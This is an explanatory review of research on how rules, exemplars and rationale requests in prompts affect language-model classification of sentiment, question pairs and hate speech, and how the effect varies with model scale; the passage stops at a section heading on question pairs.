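# Whether rules, exemplars and rationales in prompts improve language-model classification, and how the effect changes with model scale

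## Rules, exemplars and rationales in classification prompts

Text classification means assigning texts labels from a fixed set, such as marking a film review as positive or negative, a forum question as new or a repeat, or a post as hateful or not. For years, people usually built classifiers by training a model on thousands of labeled texts. A large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues, can classify texts without that training. The user gives it an instruction (the prompt) and the text, and it returns a label.

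Besides the question itself, classification prompts often include rules for particular kinds of case, worked examples, or a request for reasons. It is an open question whether each of these improves accuracy, and whether the benefit grows, disappears or reverses as models get larger or more capable.

Take a made-up sentence from a film review, with a typo in it: "I thought this film would be awfull, but it wasn't." The barest prompt consists of that sentence and the question whether its sentiment is positive or negative. To this the user can add rules. A rule is a sentence in the prompt that states how to label a kind of case, or which features of a text to ignore. Next come exemplars, each made of an input and its correct label. Last comes a request for a rationale, a stated reason for the label. With everything in place the prompt looks like this:

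> Decide the sentiment of a sentence from a film review. Follow these rules:
> 1. Typos should be irrelevant to sentence sentiment.
> 2. Present sentiment should outweigh past sentiment.
> 3. Names should be irrelevant to sentence sentiment.
>
> Sentence: a sweet and modest and ultimately winning story. Answer: positive
>
> Sentence: two hours of noise and no plot. Answer: negative
>
> For the next sentence, first state which rules apply and why, then answer.
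>
> Sentence: I thought this film would be awfull, but it wasn't. Is the sentiment positive or negative?

The rules and the modular layout follow an experiment on several models in *Functionality learning through specification instructions* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023). To test a component, researchers compare the prompt that contains it with a baseline, the same prompt without it.

The components carry different information. A rule can settle a borderline case, but only if it applies and the model recognises that it applies. Rule 1 covers the misspelt "awfull", but no rule covers the reversal in the sentence's last three words, which is what makes it difficult. Luz de Araujo and Roth note from earlier work that exemplars can convey the answer format, the set of labels, the kind of input to expect and the link between inputs and labels. Two easy exemplars convey the format and labels well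 but provide almost no information about hard cases. A request for a rationale adds no information about the task. It makes the model write about the case first, and the label then depends on that text, which can make the label better or worse.

Two other prompt components, definitions and guidelines, matter mostly for hate speech. A definition states what a label means. A guideline is a longer document of definitions, rules and borderline cases, usually written for human annotators or moderators.

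Researchers use "rationale" for three different things, and a result about one is no evidence about the others. In the prompt above, it is a reason that the model must write before its label. A user can supply reasons with the exemplars, for instance by adding "the writer calls the story winning" to the first one. This gives the model information about the feature that the label rests on. A rule can also include a reason. When Luz de Araujo and Roth had ChatGPT write its own versions of their rules, the one on typos explained that sentiment rests on the writer's emotions and opinions, which small spelling errors don't change. ChatGPT's rules averaged 37 words and the human ones 10, so comparing the two sets doesn't isolate the effect of giving a reason, because length and wording differ too.

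### The three tasks and their data

In sentiment classification the model decides whether a sentence expresses a good or a bad opinion. The standard dataset is SST-2, the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, with about 67,000 training sentences from film reviews. The "sweet and modest" exemplar comes from it. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) included SST-2 in *GLUE*, a benchmark of nine language tasks. Luz de Araujo and Roth use the SST-2 validation set of 872 sentences, so a difference of one percentage point is about nine sentences.

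Paraphrase classification usually means deciding whether two questions ask the same thing. Quora Question Pairs (QQP) contains pairs of questions from the site Quora. New's *Learning to Understand What People Ask on the Internet* gives a typical duplicate pair, "Should I learn Python or Java first?" and a longer version that begins "If I had to choose between learning Java and Python". According to Wang and colleagues, 63% of the pairs are not duplicates, so a model that always answered "no" would be 63% accurate without identifying any duplicates. Human labellers also disagree about some pairs, which limits how much a small gain on QQP can mean.

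Three hate speech datasets recur in this research. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, sampled tweets that contained words from a lexicon of hate terms. At least three crowd workers labeled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither. Of the 24,802 tweets that received a majority label, 5% were labeled hate speech. Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, collected 80,000 tweets, most of them sampled at random, and obtained five judgments on each, using the labels abusive, hateful, spam and normal.

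Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) constructed *HateCheck*, a set of 3,728 short test sentences such as "I hate immigrants" (hateful) and the nearly identical "I love immigrants" (not hateful). They converted the tweet collections to the same two-label format by merging every label except "hateful" into "not hateful", and later studies often do the same.

### Why hate-speech labels depend on a definition

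Most readers would agree on whether a film review is favourable, but they agree much less on what counts as hate speech, and datasets define it differently. Davidson and colleagues told their workers that hate speech expresses hatred towards a targeted group, or aims to demean or insult its members, but did not list the groups. Founta and colleagues also counted hatred of individuals and added attributes such as race, religion, disability and gender. Röttger and colleagues define hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one, and fix the list of protected characteristics in advance.

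Differences between definitions of hate speech change how texts are labelled. HateCheck labels the test case "Death to all capitalists" as "not hateful" because capitalists are not a protected group, but the Davidson definition, read literally, makes it hate speech. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) compared twenty definitions from research papers, platforms, official bodies and chatbots, and broke them into 14 elements, including the target, the list of attributes, exceptions, and whether hate can be implicit. One of the twenty includes social status among its grounds and gives "all poor people are stupid" as an example of hate speech, but social status is not on HateCheck's list of protected characteristics.

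Annotators also bring habits that no definition mentions. Davidson and colleagues found that their workers tended to treat racist and homophobic slurs as hateful but sexist ones as merely offensive. Röttger and colleagues later trained a model on those tweets, and it correctly classified 34.9% of the HateCheck cases about women, against 69% to 74% for the other six groups. The gap is consistent with the model having learned the annotators' habit, but doesn't prove it. In the larger collection, Founta and colleagues began with seven labels, but their workers confused several of them so badly that the researchers merged three into one and dropped another. Even with the remaining four, at least four of the five workers agreed on only about 56% of the tweets.

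So a model can lose points on a hate-speech dataset by applying a reasonable definition that differs from the annotators'. If adding a definition or rule to the prompt raises the score, part of the gain may come from closer agreement with the annotators' convention rather than better comprehension of the texts.

### Functional test suites

A functional test suite is a set of cases constructed to test specific behaviours, such as handling negation or reclaimed slurs, and grouped by behaviour. An ordinary test set is sampled from the same material as the training data, so its score is an average over whatever cases the sample contains. Functional testing comes from software engineering, where testers give a program chosen inputs and check the outputs without examining the code. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted it for language models under the name CheckList, with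 three types of test.

| Type of test | The model passes if | Sentiment example | Question-pair example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expected label (minimum functionality test) | it gives the label that the test's author set | "The food is not poor" is positive or neutral | eating "after 10pm" and "before 10pm" make different questions |
| Invariance test | its answer stays the same after a harmless change | "Cuba" becomes "Canada" in a tweet to an airline | two letters of "getting" change places |
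| Directional test | its answer moves in the expected direction, or at least not the wrong way | adding "You are lame." must not make the sentiment more positive | "England" becomes "Turkey" in one question only, so the pair is no longer a duplicate |

Invariance and directional tests need no correct label for the original text, so researchers can run them on unlabeled text. However, a model that answers "positive" to everything passes every invariance test, so a pass rate on these tests means little without results from the other types of test.

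Test suites catch failures that an ordinary test set can hide. Ribeiro and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models from the late 2010s, after fine-tuning them on SST-2. Their accuracies on SST-2 were close, at 92.7% and 94.8%. But on sentences of the form "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT failed 84.8% of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%. Negation appears in 18% of SST-2's validation sentences, and BERT classified 91.5% of those correctly. Presumably most of them had other words that gave the answer away. The scores are dated, but they show that models with similar average accuracy can differ widely on a single behaviour.

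HateCheck applies the method to hate speech, with fixed labels. Röttger and colleagues chose its 29 behaviours from earlier research and from interviews with 21 staff of organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen are distinct ways of expressing hate. The other eleven are "contrastive non-hate", meaning harmless sentences that share words with hateful ones, such as a denunciation that quotes the insult it condemns. Five annotators checked every case, and the researchers dropped those with unclear labels. They also left out humour, on which the interviewees and the literature showed no consensus. Two BERT models had macro-F1 scores of about 70 on their ordinary test sets, but correctly classified only 12.8% and 12.0% of negated hateful statements such as "No Muslim deserves to die". The models had probably learned to treat a group name next to a violent word as hate.

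An ordinary test set can fail to reveal both a classifier's failures and its improvements. *A Case Study of Efficacy and Challenges in Practical Human-in-Loop Evaluation* (Bhatt, Jain and colleagues, 2021) examined a company's detector of offensive content that had an F1 of 79.9 on 10,000 ordinary texts but failed 59% of the test cases with two typos. After the researchers added examples from the same templates to the training data, that failure rate fell to about 4%, while the ordinary F1 was almost unchanged at 79.8. The new model improved less on templates by four other writers. On one of these sets, the average failure rate fell from 26% to 19%. The model had learned some of the first writer's phrasing as well as some robustness to the tested behaviours.

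Passing a test suite is weaker evidence than failing one. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only the absence of a particular weakness, and they recommend using HateCheck alongside real-world test data. HateCheck's sentences are short, clean and in English. The later *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) dropped reclaimed slurs because most of its ten languages have no direct equivalent.

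### Accuracy, F1 and pass rate

Suppose a model labels 100 posts, of which 10 are hateful.

| | Model answers "hateful" | Model answers "not hateful" |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts (10) | 6 | 4 |
| Other posts (90) | 6 | 84 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right: (6 + 84) / 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of the model's "hateful" answers that are right, 6 of 12, or 50%. Recall is the share of the hateful posts that the model finds, 6 of 10, or 60%. The F1 score combines precision and recall through their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

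F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 / 1.1 ≈ 0.55

The same calculation for the "not hateful" class gives 0.94. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two scores, about 0.74, so the rare class counts as much as the common one. A model that answers "not hateful" all 100 times also has 90% accuracy, but its F1 for the hateful class is 0 and its macro-F1 is only 0.47.

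Real results show a similar gap. The best classifier of Davidson and colleagues had an overall F1 of 0.90, but its precision for the hate class was 0.44 and its recall 0.61, giving an F1 of about 0.51. It therefore matters which F1 a study reports. Luz de Araujo and Roth use the F1 of the hateful class for the two tweet collections, whereas Melis and colleagues use macro-F1. In the example, identical answers score 0.55 on the first measure and 0.74 on the second.

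Precision also depends on the share of hateful examples in the data. HateCheck is 69% hateful, so a model with the error rates in the table above would reach a precision of about 95% there without being any better.

A model's pass rate is the share of test cases for one behaviour that it gets right. Luz de Araujo and Roth score a whole suite by averaging the pass rates, so each behaviour counts equally however many cases it has. If a model passes 45 of 50 negation cases and 4 of 10 cases with reclaimed slurs, its score is 65%, although it got 82% of all the cases right.

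### Scale, capability and type of model

Language models store what they learn in adjustable numbers called parameters, and a model can have from millions to many billions of them. "Scale" here means the number of parameters, compared within one model family. Google's Flan-T5 is convenient for this comparison because its five sizes, from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, share the same architecture, training data and training procedure. If a prompt component hurts the small versions and helps the large ones, size is a plausible cause.

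That inference does not hold across model families. Zephyr, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters, is between the two largest Flan-T5 models in size, but its developers trained it on other data and tuned it by another method. OpenAI has not published the size of the ChatGPT model that Luz de Araujo and Roth used. Models from different families or generations differ in capability, meaning how well they do a range of tasks, whatever the reason. A chart that orders all these models by size mixes the effects of size and capability.

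The type of model matters too, especially for rationales. Instruction-tuned models, such as Flan-T5, Zephyr and ChatGPT, have had extra training on tasks described in plain language so that they follow requests rather than merely continue the text. Reasoning models, which became common from late 2024, have had further training to work through a problem at length before they answer, even if the user does not ask. Requesting a rationale can make an instruction-tuned model write out reasoning when it otherwise would not. A reasoning model may already reason under the baseline prompt, in which case adding the request changes much less.

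## An experiment that adds rules, exemplars and rationales one at a time

Luz de Araujo and Roth tested rules, exemplars and requests for reasons in a single experiment, using the same texts and seven models throughout. The work dates from 2023, and a revised version appeared in November 2024 in the *Findings* of EMNLP, a conference on language processing. Newer models have since replaced all seven, and nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment on them, so the results are only a record of how older models performed. The design is still useful because it allows a direct comparison of the components and includes an unusual test of what happens when the one rule that matters is missing from the prompt.

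The idea came from a failure of fine-tuning. Luz de Araujo's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Specification overfitting in NLP systems*, describes how he and Roth had earlier fine-tuned BERT on part of HateCheck. The model then got more than 99% of the remaining HateCheck cases right, but its F1 fell from 69.7 to 63.5 on the Davidson tweets and from 71.7 to 66.2 on the Founta tweets. It had learned shortcuts from HateCheck, which contains hateful sentences with spaces between the letters, and it flagged a harmless tweet asking for a scholarship that was typed the same way. A prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so describing the desired behaviour in words might bring the benefit without this damage.

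### Rules, prompts and models

Luz de Araujo wrote one rule for each behaviour in four test suites, 144 in all: 38 for sentiment, 53 for question pairs, 29 for hate speech and 24 for reading comprehension (answering questions about a passage). He first read the test cases and their documentation, and for HateCheck he adapted the published descriptions of the behaviours. The rules are therefore close to an answer key for the suites, and part of any rise in a model's suite score may only show that it can follow the key. A rise on the ordinary datasets is more informative, because he didn't write the rules with those texts in mind.

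Every prompt with rules contains the whole list for its task, so a question pair comes with 53 rules, of which perhaps one or two are relevant. The six main prompt types combine the components as follows, with length given in tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads).

| Rules | Exemplars | Request for reasons | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 75 |
| no | yes | no | 391 |
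| yes | no | no | 723 |
| yes | yes | no | 1,038 |
| yes | no | yes | 746 |
| yes | yes | yes | 1,163 |

The experiment tests six of the eight possible combinations of rules, exemplars and rationales, leaving out the two that request reasons without rules. Giving reasons here means naming the rules that apply and explaining why, which makes little sense without a list of rules. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of reasoning before answering from the effect of having to search through dozens of rules.

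The exemplars are four random texts from the ordinary dataset's training data, two per label in the classification tasks. None come from the test suites. This creates a mismatch for sentiment, because the suite has a "neutral" label and the film reviews that supply the exemplars have only "positive" and "negative".

Luz de Araujo and Roth tested Zephyr, the March 2023 version of gpt-3.5-turbo (the model behind ChatGPT at the time), and the five sizes of Flan-T5. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. They ran each condition once, presumably in part because OpenAI's rate limits meant that runs with the longest ChatGPT prompts took up to ten days.

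### The score G

A prompt could raise a model's score on the test suite and lower it on ordinary texts, as fine-tuning had done. Luz de Araujo and Roth therefore combine the two. D is the score on the ordinary dataset (accuracy, or F1 of the hateful class for the tweets), S is the average pass rate on the suite, and G is their harmonic mean:

G = 2 × D × S / (D + S)

Suppose a model scores 90 on the dataset and 50 on the suite. The ordinary average is 70, but G is 2 × 90 × 50 / 140, or 64.3. A model that scores 70 on both has a G of 70. Raising the first model's dataset score to a perfect 100 would increase its G only to 66.7, while raising its suite score to 60 instead would increase it to 72.

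Flan-T5-Small has a G of exactly 0 on both tweet collections under every prompt. A model that always answers "not hateful" would get the same result. It would pass the 11 non-hateful behaviours among HateCheck's 29, for a suite score of 38, but its F1 on the tweets and its G would both be 0.

The drawback is that readers can't tell from a change in G which of the two scores moved. The averages across tasks also need care, because two of the five dataset-suite pairings they cover are for hate speech, one for each tweet collection. Another is for reading comprehension, so a fifth of every average below comes from a task that isn't classification.

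### The average effect of adding rules

| Model | Parameters | Without exemplars: no rules → rules | With exemplars: no rules → rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Small | 80 million | 38.55 → 37.31 (−1.2) | 38.28 → 38.17 (−0.1) |
| Flan-T5-Base | 250 million | 55.91 → 54.08 (−1.8) | 56.60 → 55.00 (−1.6) |
| Flan-T5-Large | 780 million | 59.95 → 59.37 (−0.6) | 60.66 → 59.96 (−0.7) |
| Flan-T5-XL | 3 billion | 63.60 → 63.79 (+0.2) | 64.11 → 65.28 (+1.2) |
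| Flan-T5-XXL | 11 billion | 61.56 → 63.27 (+1.7) | 64.89 → 66.23 (+1.3) |
| Zephyr | 7 billion | 43.24 → 46.30 (+3.1) | 47.09 → 48.71 (+1.6) |
| ChatGPT | not published | 48.89 → 50.11 (+1.2) | 59.62 → 60.91 (+1.3) |

Rules lowered the average G of the three smallest models and raised it for the other four. Luz de Araujo and Roth conclude that only models of about 3 billion parameters and above benefit. In his thesis, Luz de Araujo adds that rules may distract less capable models.

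The effect changes sign between Flan-T5-Large and Flan-T5-XL. Because both models belong to the same family, size is a plausible cause. But the evidence for this change is weak. Without exemplars, the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5-XL gains 0.2 points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.19), so only the prompts with exemplars support the claim that a model of this size benefits. Nearly half of Zephyr's 3.1-point gain comes from reading comprehension, where rules raised its G from about 1 to about 9.

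The smaller models could also make some use of the rules. Luz de Araujo and Roth averaged the dataset and suite scores separately for prompts with exemplars. Adding rules raised scores on the suites, which test the cases the rules describe, by 2.0 points for Flan-T5-Base and 2.2 for Flan-T5-Large, about as much as for Flan-T5-XXL. Their losses came from the ordinary datasets, where Base fell by 2.3 points and Large by 1.0. The two largest Flan-T5 models and ChatGPT gained on both, although their dataset gains were only between 0.4 and 1.2 points.

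Each comparison in the table uses the same texts and the same model, with only the rules added, so the difference can reasonably be attributed to these rules in this wording. With one rule set, one format and one run, the experiment can't show whether another author's rules would have the same effect. Most of the p-values are below 0.001, but they only account for the chance that a different sample of test texts would have given another result. The sentiment and question-pair suites each have more than 40,000 test cases, so even tiny differences there are statistically significant. An effect of one or two points could easily depend on the phrasing. Luz de Araujo and Roth say that the wording, the prompt format and the choice of rules each need a separate study.

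When the prompt had no rules, exemplars raised the average score of every model except Flan-T5-Small. The largest gain, 10.7 points for ChatGPT, is misleading because about 10 of those points come from reading comprehension. Asking for reasons lowered the average in 12 of 14 comparisons, often by 10 points or more.

### Leaving out the rule that applies

Rules could help in two quite different ways. A model might find the rule for the case at hand and apply it. Or the list as a whole might change how the model approaches the task. To tell these apart, Luz de Araujo and Roth ran the test suites with three versions of each list. The first contains all the rules. The second leaves out the rule for the behaviour under test, so a text with a typo comes with every rule except the one on typos. The third leaves out the whole class to which the rule belongs, such as all the rules on fairness. The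 scores for ChatGPT with exemplars show the pattern:

| G score of ChatGPT | No rules | All rules | Without the applicable rule | Without its class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 91.3 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 90.3 |
| Question pairs | 77.3 | 80.1 | 78.0 | 78.8 |
| Hate speech, Davidson tweets | 28.4 | 31.5 | 31.5 | 31.5 |
| Hate speech, Founta tweets | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.0 | 38.0 |

The scores hardly change for this model or most of the others. Luz de Araujo and Roth consider this a good result, because a prompted model overfits to the rules in its prompt much less than a fine-tuned model does to its training cases.

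For hate speech, however, G would barely change even if the missing rule mattered a good deal, because removing rules affects only the pass rate on the test suite, and the F1 on tweets is so low that it dominates the score. With an F1 of 20 and a pass rate of 90, G is 32.7, and if the pass rate fell to 80, G would still be 32.0. On question pairs, a two-point drop is three quarters of what ChatGPT had gained from the rules, though it is small relative to a score of 80.

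The pass rates for single behaviours are better evidence because they don't depend on G. Averaged over models and prompt types, adding the full list changed individual pass rates by between −37 and +35 points. Adding the applicable rule to a list that already had all the other rules changed them by between −2 and +10 points. Luz de Araujo and Roth also ranked the behaviours by how much each gained from the rules. The ranking stayed nearly the same when the applicable rule was missing (rank correlation 0.89, where 1 means identical order) and when its whole class was missing (0.85). They conclude that the full set of rules matters more than even the most relevant one.

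Repetition among the rules explains part of the result. Of the 53 rules for question pairs, 13 are word-for-word copies of an earlier one, because several behaviours call for the same rule. For instance, "a verb and its negation have different meanings" appears twice. When the experimenters removed one copy for a pair about what an assistant should and should not worry about, ChatGPT cited the other and answered correctly. But repetition can't explain much of the result, because removing a whole class of rules removes the copies too.

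The rules may instead convey the general conventions of the task. A model told that typos, contractions and synonyms don't change a question's meaning can guess that other surface changes don't either. The behaviours that gained most fit this explanation, as they all concern conventions about neutral sentiment, the order of items in a comparison, or irrelevant opening sentences. The five that lost most test negation, antonyms and pronouns, which demand linguistic skill that a one-line rule doesn't supply.

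Another possibility is that a long list of rules pushes the model towards one answer. The largest gain was on pairs such as "My pet rat eats bananas" and "My pet squirrel eats bananas", each followed by the same question about animals in general, where the correct answer is that the questions mean the same. The largest loss was on pairs where the correct answer is that they differ. Many of the rules had the form "this does not change the meaning", which may have made models more likely to answer "same" and would explain both results. Two behaviours are too few to establish this, but counting the "same" and "different" answers under each prompt would test it, as would a control prompt with an equally long list of rules unrelated to the task.

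### Rules that interfere with each other

The largest loss, 37 points, involves a simple pair of questions. The first is "If Antonio and Tara were alone, do you think he would reject her?" and the second asks whether she would reject him. ChatGPT correctly classified them as different in meaning under the bare prompt, but classified them as the same when the prompt included all the rules, exemplars and a request for reasons.

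The list included a rule for this case, that "he" and "she" have different meanings. ChatGPT instead cited rule 52, which states that the order of the questions is irrelevant. That rule is about which of the two questions comes first, but ChatGPT applied it to the swapped pronouns, which it called irrelevant to the meaning. The stated reason may not be the real cause of the answer, and many of the prompts behind the 37-point loss didn't ask for reasons. Still, the example shows how a correct rule can do harm when a model misapplies it.

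In the second case the conflict comes from a closely related rule. The sentiment suite includes neutral questions with an affirmative reply, such as "Do I think this is an Indian airline? Yes", and the correct label is neutral. Two rules on the list are relevant:

- replying "yes" to a question affirms the question's sentiment
- replying "yes" to a neutral question affirms the neutral sentiment

When both were available, ChatGPT cited the first and answered "positive". It seems to have taken "affirms" as a sign of approval, although the question has no sentiment to affirm. It answered "neutral" when the whole class of rules was removed.

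Adding the class without its rule for neutral questions lowers the average pass rate on this behaviour by 16.9 points, compared with the prompt that leaves out the whole class. When that rule is included, the drop is 9.8 points. The rule therefore offsets roughly 7 points, less than half of the drop caused by the rest of the class.

This casts doubt on the largest benefit that Luz de Araujo and Roth measured for an individual rule. The rule that single positive words are positive raised the pass rate on such words by 10 points. A model hardly needs a rule to classify "perfect" as positive, but when this rule was missing, ChatGPT applied the rule on neutral words and labelled "perfect" neutral. At least some of the 10-point gain therefore probably came from correcting errors that the other rules had caused.

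Interference also occurred on the ordinary datasets. ChatGPT labelled a favourable line about a comedy set in New Delhi "neutral", citing the rule on neutral words, although the film-review dataset has no neutral label. On question pairs, it equated starting a stock market with starting to invest in stocks, citing the rule that "paraphrases preserve the question meaning". That rule is circular because applying it requires already knowing whether the two questions are paraphrases, which is what the model has to decide.

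### Human-written and machine-written rules

Luz de Araujo and Roth also had ChatGPT write a second full set of rules. For each behaviour, they gave it the behaviour's name and up to six test cases, and asked for a general rule that explains the labels or, for invariance tests, why a change to the text doesn't affect the answer. These rules are nearly four times as long as the human-written ones.

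The researchers judged most of ChatGPT's rules correct or acceptable, but some were plainly wrong. For example, HateCheck counts abuse of an individual as hateful only if it refers to a protected group, whereas ChatGPT's rule for abuse that doesn't refer to one classifies it as hate speech.

With exemplars in the prompt, the human-written rules gave a higher average than the machine-written ones for five of the seven models. The widest gap was 3 points, for Flan-T5-XL, and most of it came from reading comprehension. The machine-written rules still improved on exemplars alone by 0.8 points for Flan-T5-XXL, 0.7 for Zephyr (not significant) and 1.6 for ChatGPT. ChatGPT scored slightly higher with the machine-written rules (61.2) than with the human-written ones (60.9). Luz de Araujo finds this interesting because ChatGPT wrote the machine-written rules, but a 0.3-point difference from one run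 is too small to support a conclusion.

The quality ratings are more informative, because ChatGPT tended to have lower pass rates on behaviours whose machine-written rule was rated as seriously flawed. This is compatible with the finding that the applicable rule hardly matters. A correct rule may add little to what the model would do anyway, but a wrong one can still lead it away from the right answer.

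Rules with minor faults, mostly being too specific, were associated with higher pass rates than fully correct rules. Luz de Araujo and Roth suggest that the test favors overly specific rules. ChatGPT derived the rules from cases like those in the test, so a rule about airline crews fits a suite full of sentences about airline crews. Such narrow rules could well hurt performance on other texts.

### Prompt length

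Adding rules lengthens the average prompt from 75 to 723 tokens, and machine-written rules with exemplars bring it to about 2,500. Some of the apparent effect of rules could therefore be an effect of length. To check, Luz de Araujo and Roth counted the tokens in each prompt and computed the share of models that answered it correctly. The rank correlation between the two was −0.02 overall and ranged from −0.09 to 0.18 within single datasets and suites. They conclude that length doesn't account for the differences between prompt types.

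The figure supports a weaker conclusion. It pools all the models, so the correlation could be near zero even if long prompts hurt the small models, provided that accuracy in the large ones held steady or rose with prompt length. Prompts with more content are also longer in this experiment, so useful rules could raise accuracy while the added length lowers it, which would again leave the correlation close to zero. Separating the effects of length and content would require prompts of equal length with different content.

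### Later evidence from other tasks

In a related study summarised in his thesis, Luz de Araujo and his colleagues gave models personas with irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour. The details often lowered accuracy, even for the largest models. Explicit instructions about how the persona should affect the answers reduced the problem, but only for the largest models they tested. That agrees with the earlier finding that a model must be capable enough to benefit from written rules, although the tasks and instructions were different.

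*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is the closest later test of long rule lists. It used GPT-4o, the reasoning model o3-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, which were more capable than the models of 2023 but have since been superseded. The models explained code, gave travel advice and wrote product descriptions. Each task had 20 requirements, such as warning travellers about the weather. In the main experiment, each prompt stated ten of the 20, and the researchers measured how often the output met the stated requirements and how often it met the unstated ones.

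Leaving a requirement out lowered compliance by 22.6 percentage points on average. But in 41% of cases the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, a share that fell to 23% for requirements that apply only under certain conditions. Rules about negation or reclaimed slurs are also conditional, so newer models may still need them more often than the small changes in G suggest. The comparison is loose, because meeting a preference in a text about a trip is different from assigning the correct sentiment label.

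Compliance also still fell when prompts contained many requirements. The models met a single requirement 98.7% of the time, but with 19 at once, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama. Compliance with some requirements dropped sharply even though they didn't obviously conflict with others. For example, GPT-4o's compliance with a request to use analogies and examples fell by 81 percentage points.

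Yang and colleagues then used a search procedure to choose which requirements to state in prompts for Llama. Starting from prompts with 19 requirements, the procedure cut prompt length by more than 40% and raised average compliance by 3.8%, with the omitted requirements still counted. It tended to drop requirements that the model met without being told. Luz de Araujo and Roth always started from the full list and removed at most one class of rules, so their experiment doesn't show whether five well-chosen rules would have done better than 53.

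## The same experiment read by task and by model size

The averages in the previous section combine tasks where rules helped with tasks where they hurt. The table below shows how G changes for the Flan-T5 models and ChatGPT when the full list of rules is added to the prompt, first without exemplars and then with them.

| Model | Sentiment | Question pairs | Hate speech, Davidson tweets | Hate speech, Founta tweets |
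|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Small | 0.0 / 0.0 | −3.4 / −0.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Flan-T5-Base | +1.3 / −0.4 | −4.5 / −3.9 | −2.1 / −5.3 | −0.9 / +2.3 |
| Flan-T5-Large | +3.8 / +1.1 | −9.7 / −4.1 | +0.4 / −0.7 | +2.4 / +0.3 |
| Flan-T5-XL | −0.9 / −0.3 | −3.6 / −0.3 | +0.8 / +0.4 | +2.7 / +6.0 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | +2.0 / +0.1 | −8.1 / −2.4 | +5.6 / +4.6 | +11.1 / +6.8 |
| ChatGPT | −3.7 / −2.0 | +0.7 / +2.8 | +1.2 / +3.1 | +4.6 / +1.2 |

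Luz de Araujo and Roth find that the effect of model size differs by task. In their results, rules start to help on hate speech at Flan-T5-XL, only ChatGPT benefits from them on question pairs, and sentiment has no such transition point. Luz de Araujo's later thesis charts only the average over tasks, which suggests that rules help more as models become more capable, but this is roughly true for hate speech and false for sentiment.

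### Sentiment

Rules raised the sentiment scores of Flan-T5-Base and Flan-T5-Large when the prompt had no exemplars, but lowered ChatGPT's by 3.7 points and Zephyr's by 2.1. Sentiment is the only task on which rules helped the weaker models but hurt the stronger ones.

The number of parameters doesn't explain the change well. Flan-T5-XXL is the largest model in its family and gained 2.0 points (p = 0.015), while the smaller XL lost 0.9 (p = 0.052, so the loss could be chance). Ordering the models by their score under the bare prompt gives a tidier pattern:

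| Model | Sentiment score without rules | Change with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Small | 72.7 | 0.0 |
| Flan-T5-Base | 74.8 | +1.3 |
| Flan-T5-Large | 80.2 | +3.8 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 82.1 | +2.0 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 90.8 | −0.9 |
| ChatGPT | 93.1 | −3.7 |

Only the two models that started above 90 lost points. This is only suggestive, because the experiment covered six models and one wording of the prompt. A model that happens to do badly with a particular bare prompt will start low and have more to regain, and XXL may be such a case. Four labelled film reviews, used as exemplars without rules, raised its score to 86.9. Adding the rules then raised it by only 0.1, so the exemplars seem to have already solved whatever problem the rules solved on their own.

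Flan-T5-Large's gain didn't depend on having the applicable rule in the prompt. It scored 84.0 with the full list, 84.1 without the applicable rule, and 83.4 without that rule's whole class. The applicable rule may have mattered more for XXL, since leaving it out cut the gain from 2.0 points to 0.8, which is no longer significant.

### A label that the film reviews don't have

The experiment's design may explain part of ChatGPT's loss on sentiment. For film reviews, the prompt contains the same 38 rules as for the test suite, but the question doesn't offer the suite's third label, "neutral". Ten of the rules allow "neutral" as an answer, and seven of those require it, including "neutral words in context should be neutral".

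A model that applies such a rule to a lukewarm review answers "neutral" and is marked wrong, while a model that ignores the rules is marked right. The models that follow instructions best would then lose the most accuracy, even though they are no worse at recognising sentiment.

ChatGPT made this error on the comedy set in New Delhi, a line that it classified correctly without rules and consistently got wrong with them. Luz de Araujo and Roth don't give a count of such answers, and they chart the dataset and suite scores for sentiment without printing the values. But it is possible to work out how many errors the explanation would require. Suppose that ChatGPT scored 93.1 on both the reviews and the suite under the bare prompt, and that the rules left its suite score unchanged. For G to fall to 89.4, its accuracy on the reviews would have to fall to about 86:

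2 × 86 × 93.1 / (86 + 93.1) ≈ 89.4

That is about 60 additional errors among the 872 sentences. The number is plausible because many sentences from film reviews describe a plot or give a mild opinion. Under these assumptions, however, it is an upper limit on the errors that the label clash needs to explain, not an estimate of how often the clash happened.

ChatGPT's results with exemplars do not clearly support this explanation, even though the exemplars show only the two film-review labels. With exemplars in the prompt, rules lower its score by 2.0 points instead of 3.7, but only because the exemplars had already lowered the score without rules from 93.1 to 91.3. The score with rules is 89.4 in both cases. The drop without rules could be the same mismatch in reverse, since exemplars with only two labels may discourage a model from answering "neutral" on the suite, where that answer is often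 correct.

The label clash is probably not the only cause. When the prompt had exemplars, leaving out the class of rules related to each test case raised ChatGPT's G by 0.9 points. Only the suite prompts differ in that comparison, so the related rules must have lowered ChatGPT's score on the suite, where "neutral" is a valid answer. Without exemplars, the same change lowered G by 0.6 points, so whether the related rules hurt performance depends on what else is in the prompt.

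A rerun could test the explanation by removing the ten rules from the film-review prompts or by counting the "neutral" answers. Until someone does this, the sentiment results are weak evidence that rules harm strong models in general.

### Question pairs

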